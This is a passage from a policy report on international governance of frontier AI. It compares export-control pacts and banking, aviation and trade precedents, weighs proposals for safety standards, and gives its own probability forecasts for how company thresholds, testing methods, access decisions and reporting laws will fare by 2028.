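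Two months later the United States made a separate agreement with its partners. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported on 16 November that ten members of Pax Silica had agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task. Park (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, names nine of them: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. American officials expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week. Pax Silica had 24 members in July, so more than half had not signed when the United States announced the pact.

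The United States and nine other countries signed a declaration promising to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. For now, it changes which officials meet and what they discuss, and any common controls would come later. It covers who may obtain the technology, not how developers test it or make it safe.

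The signing came shortly before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi, and Park interprets it as an attempt to limit China's influence over AI supply chains. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily replied on 24 November with *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The foreign ministry had already been inviting more countries to join WAICO before the signing. The article and the invitation included no demand for different safety rules.

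The two groups do not divide neatly into founders and outsiders. India has no seat in the institutes' network, and the June order applied to its citizens as it did to other foreigners, but it signed the American pact and was not among the first 37 members of WAICO. Joining the stronger group may give India more influence over future export controls. But the commitment that Park quotes is to keep technology away from adversaries, and it does not rule out the United States cutting off Indian users again.

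## What the precedents predict for frontier AI safety frameworks and evaluations

Several researchers have used banking, aviation and other fields as models for AI rules. Their proposals focus more on setting up a standard than on how it would fare once excluded states objected, so the record of earlier challenges is a useful check on them.

### Arguments from the precedents

The simplest argument is that AI institutes could follow the Basel Committee, where a small group that covered most of the industry agreed on a fairly simple rule, consulted widely, revised the rule over decades and helped other countries adopt it. The institutes could start with voluntary standards, which would build up staff and working relationships. But Basel's founders already agreed on what a banking crisis looked like, and they still took nearly fourteen years after creating the Committee to reach its first capital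 accord. Governments and AI companies agree much less about which failures to guard against. A standard can also spread without having much effect, as the first accord did in many countries.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from Basel III. Under its scheme, AI developers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, and each model in use inside a company would need safeguards in proportion to its risk, much as a bank holds capital against risk-weighted assets. The main risk score multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1. If two models had the same training compute and reach, but one scored 0.8 for autonomy and the other 0.2, the first would have four times the risk score. Its developer would therefore have to test it more, isolate it better or deploy it more slowly.

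Mehta expects developers to game the scores, as banks gamed their internal risk models. As a remedy, he proposes standard scoring tables modelled on Basel's output floor. The floor is an awkward precedent because American regulators now propose to drop it. Mehta also concedes that AI companies have no balance sheet of capabilities to audit, that no market continually reprices their risk, and that no central bank could step in after a failure. He replies that he is borrowing the function of Basel's rules rather than their exact form, and that pilot exercises would test the scores. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't address founder withdrawal, since the scheme would start as voluntary and the American agencies he has in mind cannot compel companies to report.

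*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) asks who should write the rules, and rates three possible groups.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
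| Members of the AI committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The weak point is that the group with the least legitimacy would write the thresholds, the part that matters most to everyone else. The paper predicts that other countries will copy the standards because of the institutes' reputation, and suggests that the group could later submit its texts to ISO and IEC. But countries copied Basel largely because foreign investors and supervisors rewarded them for it, and nobody yet rewards a country for adopting an AI threshold. States that joined at the ISO and IEC stage would also be responding to texts already written, like those that joined the OECD's Inclusive Framework after its 15 Actions were complete.

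*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the strongest means of enforcement. A new international organisation would certify states, rather than companies, as competent regulators of AI. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold advanced chips. Similarly, American aviation regulators can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards. To keep its certificate, a state might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law, which would make enforcement the default unless governments acted together to end it.

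Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key market could set off a cascade of others, and that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. This is a serious problem because the United States and China are home to most leading developers. If either stayed out, the other members would have to give up its models or abandon the import ban. The scheme could also harm bystanders. A Kenyan firm that built its software on a downloaded Chinese model would lose its export markets if China remained uncertified, though Kenya had no say in China's decision.

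In finance, the model for this scheme is the anti-money-laundering regime. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the regime's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they concede that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess. Making market access depend on compliance can get countries to comply on paper sooner than it changes conduct.

### What carries over

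Frontier AI shares the features that contributed most to selective adoption in banking. The rules are complex, and few outsiders have the means to apply them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours ISO-style technical standards for AI, warns that standards can become trade barriers when established firms control them or smaller ones cannot afford to comply.

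Competition also gives AI developers a reason to loosen their own rules. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to companies' safety frameworks. The EU and Britain similarly delayed Basel's trading rules because the United States had not adopted them.

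Developers can also practice mock compliance by testing a model with weak tools or few attempts to keep its score below a threshold.

### What does not carry over

The most obvious difference from the precedents is that private companies wrote the frameworks, which makes the content less durable. A company can weaken a promise without drawing attention to the change. *Silent Revision* found that in 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards without explaining the change. Companies also help draft public law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

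A common standards body could make the companies' promises more durable, since no single company could change them on its own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own by early 2027, without government oversight. But this arrangement would exclude every government, not only the poorer ones, from writing the rules.

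Companies revise their rules within months, whereas the Basel Committee takes years. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic set a goal in February for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, met it in October and removed it from its roadmap 13 days later (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Frequent revision shortens the life of each version, but it may help the practice of publishing frameworks last, because a company can correct a bad rule or grant a reasonable request without reopening a treaty.

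Founders also have a security reason to exclude some states, because the details of a test for whether an AI model can help build biological weapons could help someone build one. Publishing a formula for bank capital poses no similar risk. The security risk makes exclusion easier to defend and so more durable, at least where outsiders have no substitute for the standard. Where they have one, exclusion gives them a reason to use it, which makes the standard less durable.

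The small number of developers makes a standard more durable as long as they agree. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that rules are easier to apply to a few large firms, and that other firms are likely to copy the leaders' practices. But each leading firm also matters more than a single bank would. If one of five developers abandoned a safeguard, customers could switch to that developer within days, which would give the other four a reason to abandon it too.

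Downloadable models that are nearly as capable as the best ones weaken a standard the most. TRIPS eventually ended India's supply of unpatented copies of new drugs, but no agreement requires a user to delete a downloaded AI model. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will push users towards unmonitored providers. His argument is weaker for the most capable models, which need hardware that most countries lack, but smaller versions can run on ordinary servers and can fall below the compute thresholds that trigger the EU's strictest rules.

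### A forecast for each layer

The ratings, probabilities and signs below are this report's own inferences, made by applying the six conditions from the earlier comparison to each layer of the AI rules. They cover the period to the end of 2028. For company thresholds, the adopters are other developers, since the thresholds put no duties on states.

| Condition | Company thresholds | Testing methods | Access decisions | Legal reporting duties |
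|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access at stake | Little | Little | A great deal | Little for states, much for developers |
| Cost of compliance | High for developers | High, because tests need skilled staff | Low for most users | Moderate |
| Partial adoption | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Credible rival forum | No | Possibly WAICO | No, but there are rival suppliers | No |
| Founders united | No | Mostly | No | No |
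| Seats offered | No | To a few states | No | No, but any state can pass a similar law |

The next table gives the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Company thresholds | Testing methods | Access decisions | Legal reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived intact | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Survived through selective adoption | 65% | 65% | 5% | 60% |
| Renegotiated | 5% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
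| Fragmented | 10% | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Abandoned | 15% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

These probabilities are rough because they rest on only eight episodes. A reader who gave more weight to one precedent could reasonably change any of the larger ones by 15 percentage points.

Company thresholds most resemble the complex parts of Basel, which banks and regulators could leave out with little penalty. Developers will probably keep publishing frameworks, partly because European and Californian law now requires something similar, but will drop or soften the most burdensome promises. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. *Silent Revision* notes that Anthropic's February rewrite removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Renegotiation is unlikely because no group of excluded states has asked for different thresholds. If the forecast is right, at least eight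 of the twelve companies with frameworks will still publish one at the end of 2028, but fewer than half of those will promise to halt at a stated threshold whatever their rivals do.

Testing methods are more likely to be widely used, because a regulator can copy a published method without joining anything. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new bodies, cites research which found that technical experts from rival powers readily work together on AI standards, while governments are less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The cost of skilled staff makes full adoption unlikely. Partial adoption would mean that several regulators outside the institutes' network use its guides but leave out the harder tests, such as those for AI agents. If WAICO members instead required their own tests and refused to accept the network's results, the methods would have fragmented. *Frontier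 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already assesses international recognition of certification, so later editions could help show which outcome is occurring.

Access decisions are the layer most likely to fragment. A user cannot partly adopt a decision to withhold a model, and often a single company or government makes that decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the American government's review of models before release as voluntary in name only.

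TRIPS is the nearest precedent for rules that outsiders could not escape, but its challengers had leverage over a trade round, and excluded states have no comparable leverage over AI developers. They can, however, download Chinese models instead. The estimate for fragmentation is still below 50%, because none of the eight earlier episodes ended in fragmentation and China could restrict downloads of its developers' models. The forecast of fragmentation would prove right if an American-led group applied common access controls while a sizeable group of other states relied on Chinese models under different terms. Published criteria that any foreign government could meet would point to renegotiation instead, provided that outsiders had asked for them in writing.

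Legal reporting duties should spread much as criminal laws modelled on the Budapest Convention did, because a legislature can copy them without anyone's permission. The copies will probably be uneven. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that reporting duties differ in whether they specify a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Legislatures can easily pass a law without those details, but it will be hard to enforce. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California applies its law to affect AI governance worldwide.

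Abandonment is possible, but only if the Justice Department defeats the state laws and the EU also gives up its rules. The forecast is for several new reporting laws outside the EU and the United States by the end of 2028, most of them missing at least one of the four details. A count at that point would show whether the forecast was right.

The most likely outcome for each layer is uncertain, and all four are unlikely to occur together. If the layers were independent, the chance of getting every one right would be 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.60, or about 10%. But they are linked, since an agreement between the United States and China could change thresholds, tests and access at once. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out ways for the two countries to check each other's safety commitments, but says that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.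 *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) argues for a system centred on the United Nations, which would give other states a larger role. Neither proposal is likely to produce binding rules by 2028.

### What founders could do early

Founders could probably win outsiders' support by offering less now than they would have to offer once a rival set of tests was established. In the earlier model of a state's choice, founders had to offer far more after a rival supplier appeared.

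Offering seats would help most in the institutes' network, because its members work on a shared problem, as members of the OECD's transparency forum do. The network could add rotating seats for Africa, Latin America and the parts of Asia with few members, and pay for their staff. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a say.

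More seats would slow decisions and increase the risk of leaks. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use an international monitoring body to learn companies' technical secrets. A seat could also prove symbolic if the new members never tested the most capable models and companies kept setting the thresholds alone.

States with little capacity could also adopt a simpler version of the rules. They could require developers to name a contact, hand over their framework and test results, and report serious incidents by a fixed deadline, while a shared team did the technical work. Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation monitor companies at a state's request, while the state keeps the power to penalise them. If 20 states each needed five specialists, they would need 100 people in total. A shared team of 25 might do much of the same work, because most of the states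 would be examining the same few models.

Someone would have to pay for that team, and the states would depend on its judgement. A short list of duties is also easier to satisfy without reducing any risk. Investors and foreign supervisors still gave some poorer countries reason to adopt more than Basel's Core Principles. The same could happen with AI standards unless the founders treat the simple version as sufficient in their own dealings, for example when they decide which foreign banks or hospitals may use a restricted model.

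Founders would give up less by sharing test results and incident reports than by giving access to the models. A developer could tell any affected government which thresholds a model had crossed, how it had tested for them and what serious incidents had followed. California could pass on incident reports to the countries concerned. The main risk is that some results would help attackers. Founders could limit this by sharing the finding without the method, or by following the practice of the IAEA, which restricts sensitive intelligence to a few staff who have signed confidentiality agreements.

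Results alone would give outsiders limited assurance, however, because a government that only reads a company's summary has done no testing itself. Mehta's scheme weights testing hours by the tester's access. With his illustrative weights, 100 hours of testing through an ordinary public interface count as 20, while 100 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 100, before any adjustment for the tester's independence.

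A common objection is that wider membership weakens safety rules. *International AI Institutions* describes the concern that broad groups agree slowly and settle on the lowest common denominator. It also describes the opposing concern that excluding important states, particularly China, produces a fractured and ineffective regime. The objection is strongest where every member has a veto, and where a new member has its own frontier developers to protect.

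The argument that admitting new members weakens standards is weaker as an explanation of what has gone wrong so far. Basel's capital standards rose after the 2009 enlargement, though mainly because of the financial crisis, and the largest exemption from the minimum tax went to a founding member. *Silent Revision* lists promises weakened by companies that had given no foreign government a vote.

Founders can also open some parts of a framework to new states without opening all of it. Trager and colleagues point out that a baseline for all states can coexist with stricter rules among aligned ones. New members could vote by majority on testing guides and reporting formats, so that no one of them could block a text, while developers and their home governments kept the power to halt a dangerous model. Excluded states might find that division unsatisfying, since the most important decision would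 stay with those who make it now. But it would give them information and some influence with little loss of safety, and no group of them has yet asked for a vote on when a company must halt a model.
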